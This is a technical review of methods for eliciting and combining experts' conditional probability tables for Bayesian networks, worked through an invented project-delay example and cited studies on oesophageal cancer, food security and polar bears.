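# Eliciting conditional probability tables from experts for Bayesian networks: measuring disagreement, combining estimates and checking quality

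## Bayesian networks and the tables that experts fill in

A Bayesian network models how several uncertain variables depend on one another. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows run from some variables to others, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Researchers introduced these networks in the late 1980s, often calling them belief networks, a name some papers still use. Doctors, ecologists and safety engineers now use them to reason from causes to effects (how likely is a coma if the patient has a brain tumour?) and from effects back to causes (how likely is a tumour, given the coma?).

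Drawing the arrows takes work, but the probabilities are usually harder to get. When analysts cannot estimate them from records, they obtain them from experts through a structured procedure called elicitation. However, experts disagree and do not always answer every question.

### Arrows, parents and rows

An arrow in a Bayesian network runs from a parent variable to a child variable. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, illustrates these terms with a small network from oncology. Metastatic cancer can lead to a brain tumour and can raise blood calcium. A tumour may show up on a CT scan or cause severe headaches, and either the tumour or the raised calcium may put the patient in a coma. Coma therefore has two parents, brain tumour and raised calcium.

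Missing arrows matter as much as those drawn. The absence of an arrow from metastatic cancer to headaches means that, once we know whether the patient has a tumour, learning about the metastatic cancer does not change the probability of headaches. The arrows must also never form a loop, since a variable cannot be its own ancestor.

Each variable has a conditional probability table, or CPT. A row gives the variable's probability distribution for one combination of its parents' states. Coma has two yes/no parents, so its table has four rows. In the row where the patient has both a tumour and raised calcium, the probability of coma is 0.80. The table for a variable without parents has one row.

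Together the arrows and tables fix the probability of everything the network can describe. For one complete state of affairs, in which every variable has a definite value, the calculation takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies them:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The probability of any event is then the sum of the probabilities of all the complete states in which the event happens, and a conditional probability is one such sum divided by another. Six yes/no variables have 64 complete states, so listing their probabilities directly would take 63 numbers (the last follows from the rest), while the oncology network needs only 13.

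### How fast a table grows

The tables stay small only while each child has few parents. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, calculate the size of a table by multiplying the number of child states by the number of states of each parent. The table for a three-state child with three three-state parents has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 entries, and a fourth three-state parent raises that to 243.

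These figures somewhat overstate the work, because the probabilities in a row must add up to one and the last can be worked out from the others. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, therefore count one entry fewer per row. This gives 54 and 162 for the same two tables, but the number of entries grows just as steeply. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, asked experts for all 48 entries in a table for household food security, although 36 would have been enough. They wanted each expert's median for each entry, and medians need not add up to one, so they rescaled the answers afterwards.

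The number of probabilities adds up across a whole network. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a model for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus that had over 70 uncertain variables and needed almost 3000 probabilities. The 40 variables describing the tumour itself accounted for about a thousand of them.

Where good records exist, a modeller can fill in a row without an expert by taking the past cases with that combination of parent states and calculating the share in which the child took each of its states. Drury and colleagues use as their test case a network of cardiovascular risk whose builders had 205,087 usable health records and no evident shortage of data. Few modellers have such good records. Each record must include the child and all its parents, defined as they are in the model, and every row needs enough records.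 A thousand records spread evenly over the 27 rows of the 81-entry table would give 37 per row, and adding the fourth parent would reduce that to 12. Real records are spread unevenly, so rare combinations get a handful of cases or none, and the frequency is undefined for a row with no cases.

Published statistics seldom fill the gap, because they tend to give different probabilities from those in the table. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 2013) shows this with a toy network in which HIV infection has three parents: needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use. Surveys of infected people may show what proportion of them had shared needles, but the table requires the probability of infection for someone who shares needles, for each combination of the other two parents. In the oesophagus project, the hospital had too few records because the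 disease is rare in the Netherlands, and a thorough literature search yielded hardly any usable figures, so the estimates had to come from two oncologists.

Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models in which 18 of 69 relied on expert judgement without any learning from data, and another 41 combined the two. In a review of 44 ecosystem models, 13 relied on expert judgement without data and 23 combined them. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (Barons, Hanea and colleagues, 2025) found less reliance on experts. Fewer than half of its 15 papers used experts for the probabilities, and about two thirds learnt the probabilities from data. However, 15 papers chosen to try out a questionnaire are a weak guide to the field, and the share of models that rely on experts probably varies a good deal by subject.

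### A project that may finish late

The calculations from here on use an invented example, in which a firm wants the probability that a project finishes late. The child, "project late", has two independent yes/no parents: "supplier fails", with probability 0.2, and "scope changes", with probability 0.3. The table has four rows, and each needs only one number, the probability of lateness, because the child has two states. Five experts gave estimates, but only experts 1 and 2 gave one for the case where the supplier fails and the scope changes.

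| Supplier fails | Scope changes | Weight of row | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| yes | no | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| no | yes | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| yes | yes | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.85 | no answer | no answer | no answer | 0.90 |

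The weight of a row is the probability that its combination of parents comes about. For the first row it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the plain average stands in for a proper method of combining experts, the probability of a late project is each row's figure times its weight, summed:

0.56 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.58 + 0.24 × 0.41 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.312

The same table can also be used to reason from the delay back to its causes. The two rows in which the supplier fails contribute 0.0812 and 0.0540 to that total, so the probability that the supplier failed, given that the project is late, is 0.1352 / 0.312, or about 0.43, up from 0.2. If the manager then learns that the scope also changed, the probability falls to about 0.35, because the scope change accounts for some of the delay.

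One concern in the table is expert 5's estimate of 0.70 for a scope change alone, where the other four experts gave 0.30 to 0.40. Expert 5 is not generally pessimistic, since their answers in the two rows above are in line with the others'. Expert 5 may have misread the question or experienced a kind of scope change that the others have not, but the firm cannot tell which from the numbers alone. Leaving out this answer lowers the row's average from 0.41 to about 0.34 and the probability of lateness from 0.312 to 0.295.

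The other is the last row, which only two experts answered. They may not be typical, since their average is below the whole group's in every other row. The row has a weight of only 0.06, so a true value of 0.80 instead of 0.90 would change the overall probability by just 0.006. But a manager whose supplier has failed and whose scope has changed gets the forecast from this row alone, and the row also supplies 40% of the 0.1352 in the backward calculation. Past projects would not help much either. Out of a hundred, about six would fall in this row, so one more or one fewer late project would change the frequency by about 17 percentage points.

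Any method for turning the experts' answers into a usable table has to deal with both the outlier and the thin row.

### Where practitioners part ways

Practitioners disagree on how to do this, starting with how much to ask. Asking for every entry keeps the experts' views intact but makes the sessions long and repetitive. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* gives an example in which the same question comes up 5³ = 125 times, once for each combination of parent states, and argues that an expert cannot answer so many consistently. Blomaard and colleagues describe a model of pollinator numbers in Britain for which ten experts did fill in every entry, 32 values over two rounds. To finish in time, the team reduced the number of parent states, which made the model coarser. The alternative is to ask for a few answers and calculate the rest, for instance by interpolating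 between the best and worst rows. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) goes further and advises analysts to ask only for first-order conditional probabilities, those that depend on a single variable. Such shortcuts rely on an assumption about how causes combine, because separate answers about a failed supplier and a changed scope, as in the project table, do not determine what happens when the two coincide.

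Analysts must also decide whether a group of experts should end up with one table or several. In another case that Blomaard and colleagues report, eight polar bear experts passed a spreadsheet around until they agreed on a single assessment for each table, which left no record of their individual views. The food security study by Barons, Mascaro and Hanea kept each expert's table alongside the averaged ones. Analysts can also average after running the network. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes work by Stiber and colleagues, who built a network for each forecaster and then pooled the results, giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) compares pooling before and after the network is run. In the project example, expert 1's own table gives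 a 0.255 probability of lateness and expert 2's gives 0.303. The thin row is a problem here too, because it leaves experts 3, 4 and 5 without a complete table to run.

A prior, meaning a starting estimate with a stated weight, is one remedy for thin rows. Opinions differ on whether to use one and how much weight to give it. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* combines three approaches in one network. Some tables came straight from data. Others came from experts alone, for variables that no record contains, such as how susceptible a child is to severe illness. For a third group, the experts' table served as a prior that the available records then updated. It had the weight of only one data point, so a handful of relevant cases would outweigh the experts. The firm with the late project has no records, so its five experts' answers would update a prior that came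 from somewhere else. Barons, Hanea and colleagues point out that all learning from data begins with some prior, even if it is a uniform one, so doing without a stated prior is less neutral than it sounds. Only about half of the papers they examined described their priors.

Practitioners differ over what counts as a check on the finished table. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, lists three tests: whether the probabilities match observed frequencies (calibration), whether they obey the laws of probability, and whether the expert would give the same answers again. Calibration often cannot be checked, because nobody can observe the events in question. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, start from the same difficulty and look to related disciplines for other reasons to trust a network. Many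 modellers run a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes. This helps them decide which rows deserve more of the experts' time, but it doesn't show whether the numbers are correct. Comparisons between methods have a similar limit. When Blomaard and colleagues test ways of completing a table from a few answers, they treat the table that the experts filled in by hand as the truth, so a good score means that the method reproduces the experts' answers, including any mistakes.

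## Asking experts for conditional probabilities

The most direct way to fill in a table is to ask the experts for every entry. This avoids assumptions about how causes combine, which may be wrong. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of acid and alkali. Either can kill a person who swallows it, but someone who swallows both may well survive. An analyst who asked only about each substance separately would expect the combination to be the most deadly.

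According to Renooij, the elicitation methods with the best reputation for precision are also the slowest, although some researchers doubt that the extra time gives better numbers. A common compromise is to collect rough answers for the whole table quickly, run a sensitivity analysis, and return to the entries that affect the output most.

### Preparing the experts and the questions

Renooij prefers experts who also helped to draw the network, because they already know how it defines its variables. She cites research that puts the best number of experts at about three, whereas Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, aim for 10 to 20, even though the evidence they cite shows only minor gains beyond 6 to 12. They also warn against choosing experts by reputation, because age, publications and colleagues' recommendations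 are poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide, but analysts rarely have that information. Hemming and colleagues therefore accept anyone who can understand the questions, and focus on making the group varied.

Training begins with events whose outcomes the analyst can check, such as tomorrow's weather, so that experts see their own errors and get used to the answer format. They then practise on questions from their own field, where feedback is often impossible. Many experts worry that someone will later prove their numbers wrong, so it helps to tell them that their answers need only represent their own judgement and that rough figures will do for now. Analysts also warn them about common biases, such as overconfidence and overestimating the probability of events that come easily to mind. These warnings probably do little, since the textbook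 chapter reports very limited success in removing such biases. However, Renooij points out that much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from students answering general-knowledge questions, and that weather forecasters, who judge probabilities for a living, do it very well.

Each question must specify the time, place and units and define every term. "Late" in the project table could mean a day or a month after the deadline, and the five experts may have had different thresholds in mind. Hemming and colleagues ask at least two specialists, preferably from outside the group, to review the draft questions for such ambiguities.

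Renooij recommends that two analysts attend the interview if possible. They record the answers and any remarks that do not fit the answer format. If an expert cannot answer without knowing something else about the case, the network may be missing an arrow. Afterwards the analysts check that each row adds up to 100%, and they show the expert several rows side by side and ask whether the differences look right. This replaces asking every question twice, which is impractical for a large network. In one project that Renooij cites, an expert who kept these differences in mind while answering gave much the same numbers when asked again.

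### A text beside a scale

The best-documented attempt to elicit a large network's probabilities directly from experts concerned cancer of the oesophagus. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes work with two oncologists who had little experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities. The team tried the standard methods on and off for over a year without success.

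The researchers first wrote the questions in mathematical notation, with a vertical bar between the event and the condition. The oncologists could not keep track of which side was which, and the confusion lasted over several interviews. They answered by marking all the probabilities in a row of the table on a single horizontal line labelled 0, 50 and 100. They felt that the line gave them little to go by, and they tended to space their marks evenly. Asking for frequencies ("imagine 100 patients with this kind of tumour") did not work either, because the disease is so rare that the oncologists could not picture 100 such patients.

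The team also tried gambles, in which the expert chooses between two lotteries with the same prizes. Winning the first depends on an event, such as a patient's tumour being longer than 10 cm. The analyst sets the probability of winning the second and varies it until the expert has no preference. That probability is then the expert's probability for the event. Each gamble took a long time, and the oncologists found the situations hard to imagine or unethical. Renooij gives the example of winning a two-week holiday if a patient dies.

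The method that worked, which van der Gaag and colleagues designed for this network, puts each probability into a few sentences of clinical language. One question describes a patient with a polypoid tumour shorter than 5 cm and asks how likely it is that the tumour has grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus but no further. Next to the text is a vertical scale with numbers on one side and words on the other:

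| Number on the scale | Words nearby |
|---|---|
| 100 | (almost) certain |
| 85 | probable |
| 75 | expected |
| 50 | fifty-fifty |
| 25 | uncertain |
| 15 | improbable |
| 0 | (almost) impossible |

The words came from a series of small studies. One group of people listed the expressions they commonly used, a second ranked the seven most frequent, and a third compared them in pairs, from which the researchers calculated how far apart the expressions lay. The words' positions on the scale are averages, and individuals differ. The oncologists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, because doctors in their field avoid telling patients that anything is impossible. The textbook chapter criticises "uncertain", which is ambiguous in English, and advises analysts to fit the words to each expert. Because the scale also has numbers, an expert who reads a word differently can still mark the right place.

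The analysts put all the questions for one row on loose sheets, which the oncologists spread out on the table. They began with the state that was easiest to judge and divided the remaining probability among the other states. They discussed each case and marked the scale once they agreed.

The elicitation took five interviews of about two hours each, over roughly two months. The analysts spent about ten hours preparing the sheets before each interview and two to five hours processing the answers afterwards, so ten hours with the experts required 60 to 75 hours of other work. The oncologists gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, but many of these cannot have needed much thought, since 412 of the 900 were 0 or 1, including 144 for the stage of the cancer, which follows by definition from other variables.

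The oncologists often described one row by comparing it with another, a comparison the team called a trend. For instance, they said patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than those with polypoid tumours of the same length. The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would be one level deeper. If the polypoid row were 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, from shallowest to deepest, the ulcerating row would be 0.27, 0.39, 0.22 and 0.12. Trends supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities.

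The oncologists found the method much easier than anything they had tried before, and said that they relied more on the words when they were less sure. Their approval is weak evidence for the method, because both were co-authors of the paper and had gained practice during the failed attempts. Six of the ten values they gave most often were numbers printed on the scale, including 0.15 and 0.85, and they may have chosen these because they were printed there.

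For 368 of the probabilities, the team could calculate a rough frequency from the records of 156 patients. The oncologists' figure lay within the 95% confidence interval around the frequency in 68% of these cases, but this was an easy test because the intervals were on average 0.25 wide. The network identified the recorded stage of the cancer for 51% of the patients. After the team corrected errors in the records and added three variables for missing diagnostic tests, it identified the stage for 85%. That figure is probably too high, because the team used the same patients to find the faults and to measure the improvement.

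### Errors that come with the condition

Many researchers assume that conditional probabilities are easier to judge than unconditional ones. *Towards a New Model for Causal Reasoning in Expert Systems* cites Moskowitz and Wallenius (1984), who warn that conditions introduce their own problems and that the resulting errors are neither minor nor random.

One such error is to answer the question backwards. In the project example, the probability of lateness given a failed supplier is 0.1352 / 0.2, or about 0.68, while the probability of a failed supplier given lateness is 0.43. People tend to confuse the two because they neglect how common each event is to begin with. In an experiment that Renooij describes, participants were told that a man came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and read a description that gave no clue to his profession. Their median estimate of the probability that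 he was an engineer was 50%. Describing the condition first, as a concrete case, and then asking about the outcome makes a reversal less likely.

Experts may also mistakenly give the probability of the complement, the opposite of the event asked about. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2012), in *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, suspect this happened in one country's answers to a survey on swine fever, where a moderator had translated the questions loosely. It could also explain expert 5's estimate of 0.70 for a scope change alone. If the expert gave the probability of finishing on time, the probability of lateness would be 0.30, in line with the other experts' estimates. Analysts can catch this mistake by asking about both outcomes at different points in the interview. Renooij recommends such paired questions mainly to guard against overestimation, but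 an expert who answered 0.70 to both would also reveal this mistake.

The third error, which many people make, is to assume that a variable the question does not mention has its usual value. The expert should instead treat it as unknown and average over its possible values. Suppose the firm asks how likely a delay is if the supplier fails, without mentioning the scope. An expert who assumes that the scope stays the same will say 0.58, but the right answer from the same table is 0.68, because the scope changes in 30% of projects. The swine fever team had trained its own Dutch expert to treat unmentioned variables as unknown, but believes that some of the experts in other countries, who heard only a short explanation, did not do so.

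Finally, experts may anchor on their answers to neighbouring rows. These rows often differ in the state of only one parent, so experts tend to start from their last answer and adjust it, usually by too little. An error in the first row can then affect the whole table. The textbook chapter therefore recommends asking in random order and not showing experts how their answers fit together until they have finished. Van der Gaag and colleagues did the opposite, so that the oncologists didn't have to picture a new patient for every question and could check that each row made sense. They even encouraged trends, a deliberate form of anchoring. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the entries of a row together but shuffle the rows, though none of these studies compares the arrangements.

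### The IDEA protocol

The oncologists gave only joint answers, whereas the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the individual answers. Its developers built it for biosecurity work in Australia and tested the complete protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011.

The experts first meet, usually by teleconference, to hear the purpose and go through the questions. Until the discussion stage they may consult any source and anyone outside the group, but not each other. Each then answers privately, in four steps. For the row of the project table in which only the scope changes, the facilitator might ask them to imagine 100 such projects and say:

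1. the lowest plausible number that would finish late;
2. the highest plausible number;
3. their best guess;
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between the first two.

Experts give the limits first because those who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Hemming and colleagues chose the word "plausible" to discourage limits of 0 and 100, which would be uninformative. They drop the fourth step for questions about the probability of a single event, because experts would have to state how sure they are of a degree of belief. Analysts have used both kinds of question for conditional probability tables. Barons and colleagues report that the experts on household food security answered in frequencies and those on pollinators in percentages.

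Next the analyst corrects obvious slips, such as a number in the wrong box, and converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence, typically 80%. The conversion stretches or shrinks the distance between the best guess and each limit in proportion:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the expert's limits, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level. An expert who gives limits of 30 and 60, a best guess of 40 and 60% confidence gets a range of about 27 to 67. The rule is crude, but its main purpose is to let the experts compare their ranges, and they can correct the result later. Experts often ask why they should state a confidence if the analyst then changes it. Hemming and colleagues point to an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to choose the level themselves.

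The experts then see everyone's answers on a graph, under code names, and discuss them. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The aim is to clear up misreadings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Afterwards each expert answers again in private, and the analyst combines these second answers with a formula, usually a plain average.

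In one example, the group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the other expert's guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, only three experts changed their answers, including that one, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. This is a single case, but it shows why Hemming and colleagues prefer to discuss an outlier instead of deleting it. A discussion would have given Expert 5 a chance to explain the 0.70 or notice the mistake.

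IDEA is slow. Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, the 900 probabilities of the oesophagus network would take 45 to 60 days, so using IDEA for every entry is practical only if the tables are small or the team divides the questions among several groups.

### Delphi and SHELF

The older Delphi procedure keeps the experts apart throughout. They fill in a questionnaire, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons, and they answer again, sometimes over several rounds. This prevents anyone from dominating the group or feeling pressed to agree with a senior colleague. However, two experts who understand a question differently may not find out from a summary. IDEA is a modified Delphi that adds one open discussion, and Hemming and colleagues cite research in which this addition made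 the answers more accurate.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies more on conversation. The experts usually meet in a workshop, make their judgements privately, and then see and discuss them. They then agree on one probability distribution rather than returning to private answers. It should be the distribution that a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. Software draws the curve as they work, and *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that such instant feedback helps. Because the group combines its own views, a forceful member may sway the result, whereas IDEA combines the experts' estimates with a formula.

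### What a range adds

An expert who has seen dozens of similar projects and one who has seen none can both give a best guess of 0.40, but asking for a range as well distinguishes them. A range also helps explain outliers. If expert 5 had given 0.70 with a range of 0.30 to 0.90, the other four answers would all fall within that range, and the expert would just be unsure. A range of 0.65 to 0.75 would mean that the expert really disagreed with the others or had misread the question.

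Ranges also show which entries matter. If the true probability of a late project after a scope change alone could lie between 0.27 and 0.67, the overall probability of a late project could lie between 0.28 and 0.37, with the other rows held at their averages. An equally wide range in the row where both things go wrong would move the total by only about 0.02. Analysts can also carry the ranges through the whole model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate the steps by which AI systems could contribute to cyberattacks. They fit a distribution to each expert's best guess and limits, then run the model many times with values drawn from these distributions to get a range for the final risk.

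To do this, however, the analyst has to decide whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, because standard IDEA questions do not specify which, and different readings lead to different curves. The ranges are also usually too narrow. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of the intervals that experts gave as 95% intervals contained the true value. Asking for ranges also adds to the experts' work. In the food security study, a median and two limits for each of 48 entries came to 144 numbers per expert for a single table, before any second round.

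## Building a full table from a few answers

Analysts can also ask for only a few numbers and compute the rest. Laitila and Virtanen (2022), in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*, compare methods for a child with three parents, where every variable has five states. An expert has to give 500 probabilities to fill in that table directly, but only 32 numbers with functional interpolation, 11 with InterBeta and 4 with the ranked nodes method. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about how the parents combine to affect the child.

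### Noisy-OR and causes that reinforce each other

Noisy-OR is a method for yes/no variables whose parents are separate causes of the child. Each cause that is present has a chance of producing the effect that does not depend on the other causes, so the effect is absent only if every one of them fails. A "leak" is the chance that the effect happens without any of the listed causes.

In the project table, let p1 be the probability of lateness when nothing has gone wrong, p2 when only the supplier has failed, and p3 when only the scope has changed. The leak is p1. If the supplier fails, the project finishes on time only when neither the leak nor the failure delays it, so

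1 − p2 = (1 − p1) × (1 − a)

where a is the probability that the supplier's failure would delay the project by itself. The same reasoning gives 1 − p3 = (1 − p1) × (1 − b) for the scope change. When both happen, the project is on time with probability (1 − p1)(1 − a)(1 − b), and substituting gives

P(both) = 1 − (1 − p2)(1 − p3) / (1 − p1)

Expert 1 gave 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30 for the first three rows, so noisy-OR predicts 1 − 0.50 × 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.61, for the last row. The expert gave 0.95. For expert 2, the prediction is 0.69 and the expert gave 0.85. Both experts apparently think that the two problems make each other worse, perhaps because a new supplier cannot start until the specification settles. Noisy-OR cannot represent this belief, because the first three rows determine the fourth.

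The firm could still use the formula to complete the tables of the three experts who skipped the last row. It gives 0.65 for expert 3, 0.74 for expert 4 and 0.86 for expert 5. The first two are probably too low, judging by experts 1 and 2, and the third is higher only because the formula uses expert 5's doubtful 0.70. The firm would do better to treat the computed figures as a prior that real answers can outweigh.

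Noisy-OR can also err in the other direction, as it would with the acid and alkali that neutralise each other. There is only a little evidence on how often it fits. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study of three existing networks in which noisy-MAX, an extension to variables with more than two states, fitted up to half of the tables in two of them. They also cite a network for detecting swine fever in which a leaky noisy-OR reduced the number of probabilities only from 470 to 348.

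Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, consider the independence assumption too strong for most real systems. They propose sorting the parents into groups, so that causes that interact share a group and the groups act independently. Suppose the firm adds three more yes/no causes of delay, which brings the full table to 32 rows. If the supplier and the scope form one group and the three new causes another, the experts need to judge only 4 + 8 = 12 combinations. With only two parents, grouping doesn't reduce the number of judgments, because a single group containing both is the original table. The questions also become harder to word, because a group's effect is an invented intermediate variable, and Drury and colleagues concede that probabilities for it can be ambiguous. They suggest first settling the logic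 of each group in conversation (does either cause suffice, or must both be present?) and adding probabilities only if the experts find the logic too rigid.

### Ranked nodes

Noisy-OR requires each cause to have an absent state, so it is awkward for variables such as skill or team morale. The ranked nodes method is for variables like these, whose states run in order from low to high. It places every variable on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale equally among the variable's states. In an example by Laitila and Virtanen, an employee's success at a task depends on skill, concentration and the difficulty of the task. Each variable has five states, so "very low" skill covers 0 to 0.2 and "very high" covers 0.8 to 1. The scale for difficulty runs the other way, because harder tasks make success less likely.

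The analyst then chooses a formula that turns the parents' positions into one position for the child, such as a weighted mean, a weighted minimum (which pulls the child towards the parent with the lowest position), a weighted maximum, or a mixture of the minimum and the maximum. The expert supplies the weights and a variance. For each row, software draws a bell curve around the child's position, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the area over each slice as the probability of that state. Because each parent state is also a slice, the software repeats this for many points within the parents' slices and averages the results.

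The choice of formula can determine whether the table matches the expert's answers. The expert in the example thinks that if skill is very low and everything else is favourable, success will most likely be medium and next most likely high. If skill is very high and everything else is unfavourable, success will most likely be low and next most likely very low. A weighted mean cannot match both answers, because the first requires a weight on skill between 0.38 and 0.50 and the second requires one between 0.14 and 0.25. A weighted minimum can match them, because it lets one bad factor lower the result more than one good factor raises it.

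Experts who do not know the mathematics have little chance of working this out, and in practice they often adjust the formula, weights and variance by trial and error. Laitila and Virtanen replace much of this guessing with questions like those above. For each row where one parent is at the opposite extreme from all the others, the expert names the child's two most probable states. A program then finds which formulas and what range of weights can reproduce the answers, and the expert picks weights from that range.

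The method cannot represent some beliefs under any settings. The child's two most probable states are always adjacent, so the method cannot represent a child that tends to be either very good or very bad. If all the variables have the same number of states and every parent is "medium", the child's most probable state must also be "medium", whatever the weights. The analyst can split the table and use a separate formula for each part, but this requires more questions.

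Hassall, Dailey and colleagues (2019) ask experts for even less in *Facilitating the elicitation of beliefs for use in Bayesian Belief modelling*. Their software takes two answers per parent, its importance and the direction of its effect, and drafts a table that the expert can edit. Each parent's state gets a score from 0 to 1, and the weighted average of the scores becomes the probability of the higher of two child states. In the project example, this gives 0 when nothing has gone wrong and 1 when both things have, whatever the weights. Expert 1 gave 0.10 and 0.95. If the child has an odd number of states, the middle one gets the same probability in every row (a third, if there are three). The method therefore depends on experts editing the draft, but Barons and colleagues report that users changed fairly little, because they were short of time or unsure of their own views.

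### InterBeta, step by step

InterBeta starts from two complete rows, the best and the worst, and places all the others between them. It needs ordered states and assumes that a beta distribution can describe every row. Beta distributions are curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. A larger α shifts the curve towards 1, a larger β shifts it towards 0, and equal values make it symmetrical.

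Suppose the firm splits "project late" into three states: on time, slightly late and very late. High values on the scale mean a good outcome.

1. The experts give the row in which nothing has gone wrong and the row in which the supplier fails and the scope changes. Software finds the beta curve that best fits each. When the analyst has no answers at all, the defaults are Beta(4, 1) for the best row and Beta(1, 4) for the worst. With three states, the best row then gives on time 0.80, slightly late 0.19 and very late 0.01, and the worst row gives the reverse.
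2. Every row gets a weight W between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). In the simplest version this is the average of the parents' scores. If the supplier fails and the scope stays the same, the scores are 0 and 1, so W = 0.5.
3. The weight interpolates the two parameters:

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

β = W × β(best) + (1 − W) × β(worst) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

4. Software cuts the curve, here Beta(2.5, 2.5), into three equal slices. The area over each slice is the probability of one state, which comes to about 0.233 for very late, 0.535 for slightly late and 0.233 for on time.

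Averaging the probabilities of the best and worst rows would have given 0.41, 0.19 and 0.41. A project with one problem would then usually be either on time or very late, which few people would believe. Interpolating the parameters moves the distribution's peak gradually from one end to the other.

The functional interpolation method works on the same principle, but the experts give a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states, and the original version uses normal curves. Three parents require eight rows, however many states each parent has. If every parent has only two states, as in the project table, those rows are the whole table and the method saves no work.

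InterBeta's simplest version treats the parents as equally important, so the row with only a scope change would get the same probabilities as the row with only a failed supplier. In the food security study, Expert A thought that 90% of households with a high income and good physical access to shops would have high food security even if food availability was poor. For households with a low income but good access and availability, Expert A's estimate was 28%. InterBeta computed 51% for both. Barons and colleagues found that the method generally flattens rows in which the expert put most of the probability on one state.

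The remedy is to ask the experts more questions. In their sample script, the expert fills in the best and worst rows, names the most important factor and rates the others against it, for example as "80% as important". Experts can also weight every state of every parent, which allows for a parent whose middle state is nearly as bad as its worst, or they can weight every row. Only row weights (or separate beta curves for each row) can represent parents whose effects depend on one another, but they require experts to consider every row again, although they give just one number for each. Barons and colleagues suggest first computing the row weights with a version that needs fewer answers, then letting the experts correct them.

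Modellers have begun to use the method. *Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining*, a study of the Chatham Rise in the Pacific, interpolates between best and worst cases to reduce the experts' workload.

### How closely the computed tables match

Blomaard and colleagues took 34 tables that experts had already completed, rebuilt each one from part of its information, and measured the difference. They supplemented these with simulated tables. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the rows:

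D = sum over child states of P × ln(P / Q)

Here P is the experts' probability of a state and Q is the computed one. The divergence is 0 if the two rows are identical. If the experts' row is 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.13 for a computed row of 56% and 44%, and about 0.35 for one of 39% and 61%. The second measure is the share of rows in which both tables have the same most likely state.

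The largest table, on sea ice in the polar bear network, has three parents, 72 rows and 288 entries:

| Method | Numbers from the experts | Divergence | Same most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta with weights for parent states | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta with row weights | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
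| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Ranked nodes, settings computed from elicited rows | 32 | 0.28 | 54% |
| Functional interpolation with beta curves | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

Parent weights seem to offer the best balance between accuracy and the number of answers needed, and Blomaard and colleagues recommend that version. The weights add three numbers and lower the divergence from 0.23 to 0.13, while the next seven numbers barely help. Oddly, adding an expert's own middle row to the best and worst rows raised the divergence with parent weights from 0.13 to 0.65.

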